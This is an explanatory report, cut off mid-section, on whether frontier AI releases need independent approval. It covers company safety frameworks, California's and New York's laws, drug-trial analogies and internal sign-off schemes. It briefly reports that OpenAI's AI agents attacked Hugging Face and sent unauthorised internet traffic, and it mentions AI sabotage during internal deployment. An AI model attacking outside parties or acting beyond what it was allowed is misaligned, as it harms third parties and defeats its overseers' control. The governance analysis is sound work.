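# Independent approval before the release of high-risk frontier AI systems

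## How a frontier model is released and who decides today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Only a few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and each currently decides largely for itself when a model is safe enough to release. If independent approval were required, a company could not release a model until someone who gains nothing from the release had agreed.

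The proposal has become more pressing as models have become more capable. Developers now test whether their models can help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act outside human control. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google and Anthropic were already reporting models close to the danger levels they had set for themselves.

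Most of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that rely on these frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires one. Under both laws, the developer still writes and applies its own framework.

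### From the end of training to general release

Deployment means putting a model to use among the developer's own staff (internal deployment), selected users (limited deployment) or the public (general release). OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

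During research the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI now says frontier training should happen without live internet access. The developer can already stop a model at this stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, the most dangerous level, even if no one plans to release it. OpenAI also reports that it has paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

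The capability tests come next. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, staff run large batches of tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, then weigh further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model and slower tests by outside evaluators. A low score can help rule an ability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI treats the abilities that one round of testing reveals as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more from the same model.

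Staff compare the results with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological weapons, for example, begins where a model gives a novice with basic technical training "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That word leaves plenty of room for argument, and the company describes its final finding as a holistic judgement. An objector at this stage would insist that the model has crossed the line, or that nobody can rule it out. (OpenAI says that it has treated models as over the line on the second ground alone.)

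The developer also sets the capability thresholds and can change them. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. Stelling and colleagues noted that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber abilities above those thresholds, and that its final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them.

If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users, and guarding it more closely against theft. Somebody then has to judge the remaining risk. At OpenAI, an internal group does this using one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI has since added safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so refusing approval means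 rejecting that argument. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce that risk.

Internal deployment comes next. It is easy to overlook because customers don't see it, but a model used inside an AI company may have access to the code, training and safety tests of its successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies this as the setting where sabotage by an AI system is most likely to become possible in the near term. The company could bar staff from using the model or restrict what it can access, but outsiders are badly placed to demand either. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

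In a limited deployment, the developer chooses the users and can vet and monitor them. Saying no at this stage may simply mean keeping the model within that small group.

A developer's last opportunity to hold back a model comes before general release, and developers sometimes take it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. When a developer does release a model, it normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was 123 pages long. A card published on launch day reaches the public after the developer has decided to release the model, so the public can use it to criticize the release but not to prevent it. xAI launched Grok 4 without a card, although its framework contained a commitment to share evaluation results.

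### Hosted access and downloadable weights

The consequences of that last decision depend on the form of the release. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers. If a danger comes to light, the developer can add a filter, close an account or switch the model off for everyone. These steps stop further harm but do not repair harm that has already happened.

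An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Once people have copied the files, the developer cannot shut the model down, because deleting the original leaves every copy in place. A corrected version replaces the old one only where users choose to install it, and the download does not include filters that ran on the developer's computers. Users can also retrain the model to drop its refusals. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the option of rollback and shutdown afterwards. A developer that posts the weights gives up that option, which leaves approval before release as the only safeguard. Theft of the weights has much the same result, which is why the frameworks treat security as a safeguard in its own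 right.

### What an approver may be able to do

Discussions of "oversight" often fail to distinguish between approval, review, sign-off and audit. A release may not go ahead without approval, whereas a review only informs the decision, however thorough it is. Sign-off is approval given by an identified person or body that is accountable for it afterwards. An audit examines whether a company's controls exist and work, and an auditor can complete one without looking at any single release. Anthropic's roughly annual outside check, for example, is an audit of whether the company followed its own procedures, not of whether the outcomes were good.

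The powers that someone may hold over a release form a scale, from weakest to strongest:

1. To be informed. The holder learns what the developer has found or decided. In OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company undertook to brief its board's safety committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.
2. To advise. The holder recommends, and the decision-maker may disagree.
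3. To delay. The holder can stop the release for a time, for instance until staff repeat a test, but cannot stop it for good.
4. To veto. The holder can stop a release that others have already approved.
5. To be the required signature. The release cannot go ahead until the holder has agreed.

Giving someone a veto is quite different from requiring their signature. Someone with a veto has to notice the problem, get the evidence and oppose the release, usually with a launch date approaching. If they are busy or badly informed, the model is released. A required signatory can stop the release by doing nothing, so the people who want to launch have to produce the evidence.

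An approver is independent if they gain nothing from the release and the people who want it cannot cut their pay, dismiss them or replace them. A chief executive may meet none of these conditions, even when the release requires their approval.

### Who makes the final decision

The table shows who makes the final decision at six developers. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

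| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report when comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 |
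| Google DeepMind | Not clearly stated; the framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without settling whether they advise or oversee | As scored in 2025 |
| Meta | A specific leadership team | As scored in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | As scored in 2025 |
| xAI | Not clearly stated; the decision procedure is vague | As scored in 2025 |

None of the six requires approval from anyone outside the company as a general condition of release. Anthropic's Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, comes closest to an outside approver, but its approval is required only in the one case.

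Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI looked at a wider group, the twelve companies that had published a framework as they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted parts covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They scored every company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results.

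Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so a lack of examples to follow does not explain the low scores.

Only three of the twelve companies scored above 10% on the criterion closest to independent approval, which is having a board-level committee that oversees risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each received 90%, and Anthropic received 25%. Anthropic had no designated risk committee, and earned its score because its board approved changes to the policy and received reports. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, but the companies seldom name anyone above the executives who could overrule those decisions.

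The scores cover companies' written frameworks, and a company's practice may be better or worse than what it has written. The scores also don't measure quality, so a developer can score well for having thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch anything. A score on a single criterion can be very misleading, as Naver's framework earned 90% for board oversight but 10% overall.

Two of the scored frameworks have certainly changed since they were assessed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the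 whole industry, and the company now says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Later revisions gave the Trust more power. Anthropic records that since April 2026 the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The 25% score for board oversight is therefore out of date, though it is hard to say whether the policy as a whole has become stronger or weaker.

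OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, but that document refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the older framework. In the July breach, OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's November post still names the same advisory group and board committee, but says only that decisions "may be" reviewed with the group.

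### The conflict of interest

Nearly everyone in the middle column of the table gains when a model is released. A release brings in revenue, supports the company's valuation and keeps it level with its rivals. Much of the possible harm falls on third parties, meaning people other than the developer's owners, staff or customers. OpenAI's working definition of a severe risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and most of the victims of such an incident would have had no say in the launch. Newman and colleagues conclude that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", and note that food and medicine makers lost that privilege long ago. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for outside parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

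The directors' legal duties do not obviously close the gap. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public benefit, they must balance profit against that benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Company law is more developed for conflicts among owners. When a controlling shareholder or group makes a deal in its own favour, minority shareholders may lose and cannot outvote the controller, so the law requires or rewards approval by people with no stake in the deal. It is less clear whether such approval can also protect people outside the company.

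There are four main views on who should approve a high-risk release. Some would leave the decision to the developer, which knows the model best and may fall behind less careful rivals if it alone waits. Others would keep the decision inside the company but require named people to sign off and be accountable for it. A third group wants approval from experts whom the developer neither employs nor controls. A fourth would require government approval, much as a company may not sell a new medicine until a public authority has agreed.

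## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

The people who train a model know it better than anyone else. They know how thorough each test was, and they can often tell a real danger from a flawed experiment. An outside approver would see only part of this evidence, probably late, and would have to work fast. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, pointed to near-weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An approver that took a month to review each release would soon be judging models that their developers had already replaced.

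A drug company knows its drug better than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, and it supplies the trial results, but the FDA still decides whether the company may sell the drug. Defenders of the developer's right to decide therefore need arguments beyond the developer's better knowledge of its product. They say that approvers refuse too much, that there is no agreed standard yet for approvers to apply, that disclosure and liability can punish bad decisions without prior approval, and that approval requirements protect established companies from new competitors.

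### The two errors of approval

An approver can approve a harmful system or block a useful one. In drug testing, statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a Type I error and rejecting an effective one a Type II error. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. A regulator that rejected every drug would never make a Type I error, but it would deny patients every new treatment.

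Wrong refusals also harm people, but the victims are hard to see. A patient who dies because a regulator rejected an effective drug will probably never know that it would have worked, while a patient injured by an approved drug can usually find out why. Similarly, an unreleased model might have helped somebody develop a vaccine or repair a hospital's software before an attacker got in. An approver who gains nothing from a release but takes the blame if it goes wrong has good reason to refuse.

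The usual rule for weighing the two errors is to release a system only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose that a release has a probability p of causing harm of size H, and otherwise brings a benefit of size B. The rule allows the release if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

or, put differently, if the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), are lower than B/H. If the possible harm is 99 times the benefit, the probability of harm must be below 1%. If harm and benefit are equal, anything below 50% will do. No single standard of proof can therefore suit every release.

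The rule doesn't settle who should apply it. A developer keeps only part of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. If it keeps a tenth of the benefit and bears a hundredth of the harm, it will accept odds of harm ten times higher than the rule allows. An approver who gets the blame for harm and none of the benefit will refuse some releases that the rule allows. The argument from wrong refusals therefore favours leaving the decision to the developer only if the developer's bias is smaller than the approver's.

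### How strict drug trials should be

Drug regulation offers some evidence on how large the approver's bias can be. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict trials for 25 of the most lethal diseases should be to minimize expected harm to patients.

In a standard trial, researchers give the drug to half the participants and a placebo or the existing treatment to the other half. The drug passes if the difference between the two groups is large enough. By convention, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the trial is big enough to give an effective drug about an 80% chance. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the same work, points out that these values came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Rejecting a good product in a factory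 matters much less than rejecting a good drug for a dying patient.

Montazerhodjat and Lo replaced the fixed values with costs, measured in health rather than money. If an ineffective drug passes, everyone who takes it suffers the side effects for nothing. If an effective drug fails, everyone who needed it still has the disease. They measured the severity of each disease on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data from 2010:

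severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The same formula gave 0.07 for the harmful effects of medical treatment. The analysis also included the harm from the trial itself, since participants may be taking a useless drug and each additional participant delays an effective drug for everybody else. The aim was to find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, assuming the drug had an even chance of working.

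For pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug harms a patient about ten times as much as taking an ineffective one, so the best trial is lenient. Isakov and colleagues found that an ineffective drug would pass it 23.9% to 27.8% of the time, roughly ten times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer the best rate was only 1.2% to 1.5%, so the conventional trial was too lax. The table gives some results from the paper's 2015 version, which differ slightly from the published ones.

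| Disease | Severity | Participants in each half of the trial | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Chance that an effective drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 98.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
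| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

In that version, the 2.5% convention was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that a conventional trial with a 90% chance of passing an effective drug would be the best choice for a rare, mild disease, with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02. Regulators also apply the convention to common and deadly diseases.

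This is good evidence that an official approver can be far too cautious, especially where people have most to gain, but it isn't an argument for removing the approver. Even the lenient trial for pancreatic cancer would stop about 72% of ineffective drugs, and for some very common diseases the calculation supports stricter trials than the present ones. The exact numbers also depend on rough assumptions, such as that every drug has the same side effects and an even chance of working. In the model, doubling the odds that a drug is ineffective has the same effect as halving the severity of the disease, so assuming that fewer drugs work would move many of the lenient results back towards 2.5%.

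The FDA has since become somewhat more flexible. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the agency's 2026 draft guidance allows some trial designs that do not keep to a fixed Type I error rate, if the company and the agency agree and the company justifies the design in other ways. The document is only a draft, and the FDA notes that its guidance generally creates no enforceable duties. Still, a regulator can evidently relax its standards of proof without giving up its power to refuse approval.

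### Why the calculation is harder for AI

An AI developer can't run the equivalent of a drug trial before release. A general release affects people who never use the model, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. One user among many millions may also be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 trial users cause no incident, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in every 1,000 users would cause one. Among millions of users, that rate could still mean thousands of incidents.

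The harm is harder to estimate too. In the drug model, the harm from a wrong approval cannot exceed the side effects multiplied by the number of patients. If an AI model helped somebody make a contagious pathogen, the harm could spread well beyond the model's users and continue after the developer had switched the model off. If anyone could download the model's weights, the developer couldn't switch it off at all. When H has no obvious upper limit, the rule gives no clear answer, because an approver who imagines a large enough harm can justify refusing almost anything.

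In the model, a drug either works or does not, whereas a single AI system can be useful to nearly everyone and dangerous when used by a few people. An approver therefore has options besides approving or rejecting the system, such as limiting its deployment or requiring stronger safeguards.

Wrong refusals may also do less harm than they do in medicine. Someone with pancreatic cancer may have no other treatment, but most people waiting for a new AI model can use the previous one or a rival's. They go without the improvement until the delay ends, which could still be serious if, for example, defenders needed the new model to find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. But for ordinary uses, the drug results probably overstate the case against refusal.

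### Whether binding standards can come too soon

An approver needs a standard to apply, and in 2024 there was a strong argument that none existed. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared AI with industries that have mature methods for managing risk. The US nuclear regulator estimates the probability of a specific kind of accident, damage to the reactor core. The FDA generally asks for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI developers face a much broader and vaguer set of risks.

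Karnofsky took biological and chemical weapons as an example. To manage that risk properly, a developer would need to know which steps of weapons production AI could help with, for which weapons and attackers, and by how much. It would also need to know how to recognise a model with this ability, and how to stop attackers from getting its help or stealing it. In 2024 the concern was about future systems, so nobody could study examples, past incidents or accident rates. He suspected that solid answers might be impossible until dangerous systems existed, and that mature risk management could take decades.

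Karnofsky proposed developing safety practices the way technology companies develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and revising it. He regarded AI companies' if-then commitments (if a model has this ability, we will add that safeguard) as such early versions. Google DeepMind, for instance, described its first framework as exploratory. Premature regulation could entrench bad ideas, and Karnofsky thought that even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards might do so. He still wanted governments to encourage companies to develop and revise their practices quickly, rather than do nothing until the field matured.

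Much of what he hoped for has since happened. Most leading developers have published frameworks and revised them, which gave lawmakers a model for legislation. In 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Its legislature reasoned that the major companies had already adopted them voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public.

Developers have not always improved their policies when revising them, however. xAI dropped its specific thresholds, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Most companies also haven't adopted the best governance practices already in use. An approver could start from those practices before the science is finished.

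The claim that there is nothing to study was reasonable in 2024 but is no longer true. OpenAI now treats some of its models as over its capability thresholds, and its agents attacked a real company in July 2026. Learning from mistakes has also become more dangerous. A company can revise its framework after a small failure, but if the first serious failure kills thousands of people, revising the framework afterward won't save them.

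### Disclosure instead of approval

California and New York both require developers to disclose their risks rather than seek permission to release a model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review both when they decide to deploy a model.

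The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and stating how much outside evaluators were involved. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

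None of this gives the state a say in a release. The company may publish its report at the same time as it releases the model, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company with these duties. The court orders available under SB 53 protect whistleblowers and cannot stop a model. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

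Incident reporting has gaps too. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company may have no duty to report a theft before someone gets hurt. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that SB 53 also does not require a kill switch or a fixed set of tests, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

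New York came closer to creating a power to stop a release. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, would have banned any deployment that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would have required an independent audit every year and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction to block a release. Developers would not have needed approval beforehand, so they could have gone ahead unless somebody took them to court.

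The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still allowed injunctions and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection resembles Karnofsky's worry about binding rules that arrive before anyone can say exactly what they require.

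New York's governor had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text with duties very close to California's, which require transparency but do not ban dangerous releases. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law also omits the outside audit and the whistleblower protections. The new maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

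New York's law remains stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further rules, so the law could become more demanding without another vote. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Whether liability can replace a gate

Disclosure only informs people, so it can replace approval only if someone can make the developer pay for a bad decision. In theory, a developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused would have to weigh that harm in full before each release, and it could use everything it knew to do so. It would not have to convince an approver, and useful models would not wait in a queue. Published frameworks and risk reports would help courts decide whether the developer had been careless.

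The two state laws create little of this liability. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains that New York's law gives private individuals no right to sue. Victims would have to rely on older law, which SB 53 leaves in place. It is unclear how well that law fits AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a new White House task force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, that is still considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

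Even a perfect liability law would make a developer pay only after the harm was done. The prospect of paying would deter a developer that expected to be caught and could afford the damages, but the damages for the largest harms could exceed everything the company owns, and anything beyond that would cost its shareholders nothing. Liability therefore deters least when the potential harm is largest, which is also when the case for approval is strongest. It is a much better substitute for approval where harms are modest, frequent and easy to trace to the model.

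### Approval and the protection of incumbents

Approval could also reduce competition. Preparing a safety case, paying for outside tests and waiting for an answer take up a larger share of a small company's resources than a big one's. The biggest developers would know the approvers best and probably help write the standards. They could then support strict rules in public and benefit when new rivals failed to meet them.

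Ferguson is the most prominent current official to warn of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and an exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate. Ferguson responded that companies asking for both regulation and such an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

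Both men have a point about who writes the rules, but neither was discussing approval by someone independent of the developers. Ferguson was most suspicious of regulation combined with permission to coordinate, and a government can introduce an approval rule without giving that permission. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticised.

A rule can also exempt small companies. California and New York both reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and an approval rule could use the same threshold. Most start-ups would then never need approval, while the incumbents would need it for every high-risk frontier model. The drawback is that a small company may one day build something just as dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged this possibility and left it for future legislation.

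Not everyone who worries about the power of large technology companies concludes that developers should decide for themselves. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She was responding to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among leading AI companies.

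Competition also weakens the case for leaving each developer to decide alone. In August, Ferguson called the rivalry between model developers "pretty ferocious" and took the pace of releases as a sign of a healthy market. At that pace, a developer that wants another month of testing may lose customers before the month is over. Amodei asked for coordination because of this problem, although OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the companies needed no exemption simply to talk about safety. Developers can still choose to wait, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer that waits alone bears the whole commercial cost, and the public gains little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

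## The case for sign-off by designated people inside the company

A developer can make the release decision internally and still make it harder to decide carelessly. On this view, a company may not release a high-risk model until a designated person inside it has signed off. That person is named, sees all the evidence, can stop the release, and is accountable for approving it. The signer could be an executive, a safety officer or a director.

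Supporters of sign-off accept much of the case for leaving release decisions to developers. An insider doesn't have to wait for evidence to reach another organisation, and a regulator's backlog doesn't delay useful models. But they complain that it can be hard to find out who in the company made the decision. A launch follows from many smaller choices about which tests to run, which incidents to treat as minor and which warnings to pass upward. If it goes badly, each team can blame another. A designated person who expects to defend the launch personally has a reason to ask for a missing test before signing.

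### A named owner for every decision

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the most detailed recent proposal of this kind. They argue that people lose control of AI by delegating one decision after another until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want every AI company to state publicly who inside it can stop a model and who answers for letting one through. A proper answer would contain four things:

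1. A decision owner. This must be a person, since a committee or a job title cannot explain itself afterwards.
2. The date on which the arrangement took effect, or will do so.
3. A number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after somebody objected.
4. A stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers. If neither has happened, the company should admit it.

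Staff would also start a record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Staff would add the outcome later.

Suppose a tester finds that a model will help with dangerous laboratory work if the user spreads the request over several conversations. The tester files an objection before the launch meeting, and the decision owner accepts it or overrides it in writing. The tester's pay and promotion must not depend on the launch. If the owner releases the model anyway, the public summary of the record shows that the owner overrode a warning but doesn't name the tester.

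A named signer may become too cautious, for the same reason that a regulator may. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They propose that later reviews judge how the signer decided and ignore the outcome. A signer who weighed the evidence and was unlucky could then point to the record, but one who ignored a warning without giving a reason could not. This is sensible but hard for reviewers to do, because they will know about the disaster when they judge the decision.

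The signer also needs time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two would be a sign that problems in one model remain open when work on the next begins, though they don't claim that checking should take any particular share of the time. In May, before the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic, but they understood its significance only after an audit in July.

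The evidence for internal sign-off is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that most began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. They acknowledge that governance theory doesn't establish that their measures would work. For now they ask companies only to publish their arrangements, which any company could do without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. They don't think internal sign-off is enough in the long run, and they also want an outside supervisor with the power to stop a release.

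### A safety committee on every board

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, would give the responsibility to directors. They propose that state company law require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are experts in the subject. They model it on the board committees that public companies in the United States already have for audit, executive pay and the nomination of directors. They doubt the effectiveness of the unusual governance structures that AI companies have designed for themselves, and cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, including both leaders of its team on controlling superintelligent AI.

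The board committee that Fan and Nguyen propose would monitor the risks of the company's technology, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. They don't give it the power to stop a release, so it would only advise. It would still change a good deal in practice, because few of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had a board committee that oversees risk.

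Some details of the proposal would weaken the committee's independence. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the trade association for American venture capital could keep a list of candidates, and they describe venture capital as a world where everybody knows everybody. A director who blocked a profitable launch might therefore lose future appointments. They also want the committee to make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". The committee would then protect people outside the company only where their interests coincide with the shareholders'.

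A committee also spreads responsibility over several people, which Rosenbacke and colleagues want to avoid. A company could address this problem by recording how each member voted.

### Two signatures that the law already requires

In the European Union, a medicine maker may not sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person available at all times. This person normally has a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject, and at least two years of practical experience. They must confirm that the manufacturer made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require, and then record the certification in a register. National authorities can enforce these duties, and the directive lets countries suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

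In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

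The Qualified Person is closer to what supporters of AI sign-off have in mind, because each batch needs a new signature, which the signer can refuse to give. Executives certify a report on the business, and much of what they certify is their own work. But the threat of prison gives them good reason to ask each division head to certify the division's figures first, so that responsibility extends down through the company.

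Neither signer is independent. The manufacturer employs or hires the Qualified Person, and executives usually own shares in the company whose accounts they certify. Their signatures are credible because outsiders set the standard and punish abuse. A Qualified Person compares the batch with a specification that a regulator has approved. Executives follow accounting rules that they did not write, and an outside auditor examines the annual accounts. At an AI company, however, the signer applies thresholds that the company set and can change.

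A signature is also weak evidence of what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over the company's accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI has one of the most elaborate internal chains of approval. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff assesses how a model could cause severe harm, whether it has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and gives advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

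The committee started out much weaker. OpenAI created it in May 2024, six months after the board had dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board and that Altman would be one of its first four members. By that September he had left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment for the release of its o1 model. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

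In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation under the foundation's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI has therefore promised two state governments that it will preserve many of the committee's powers.

#### The committee's powers

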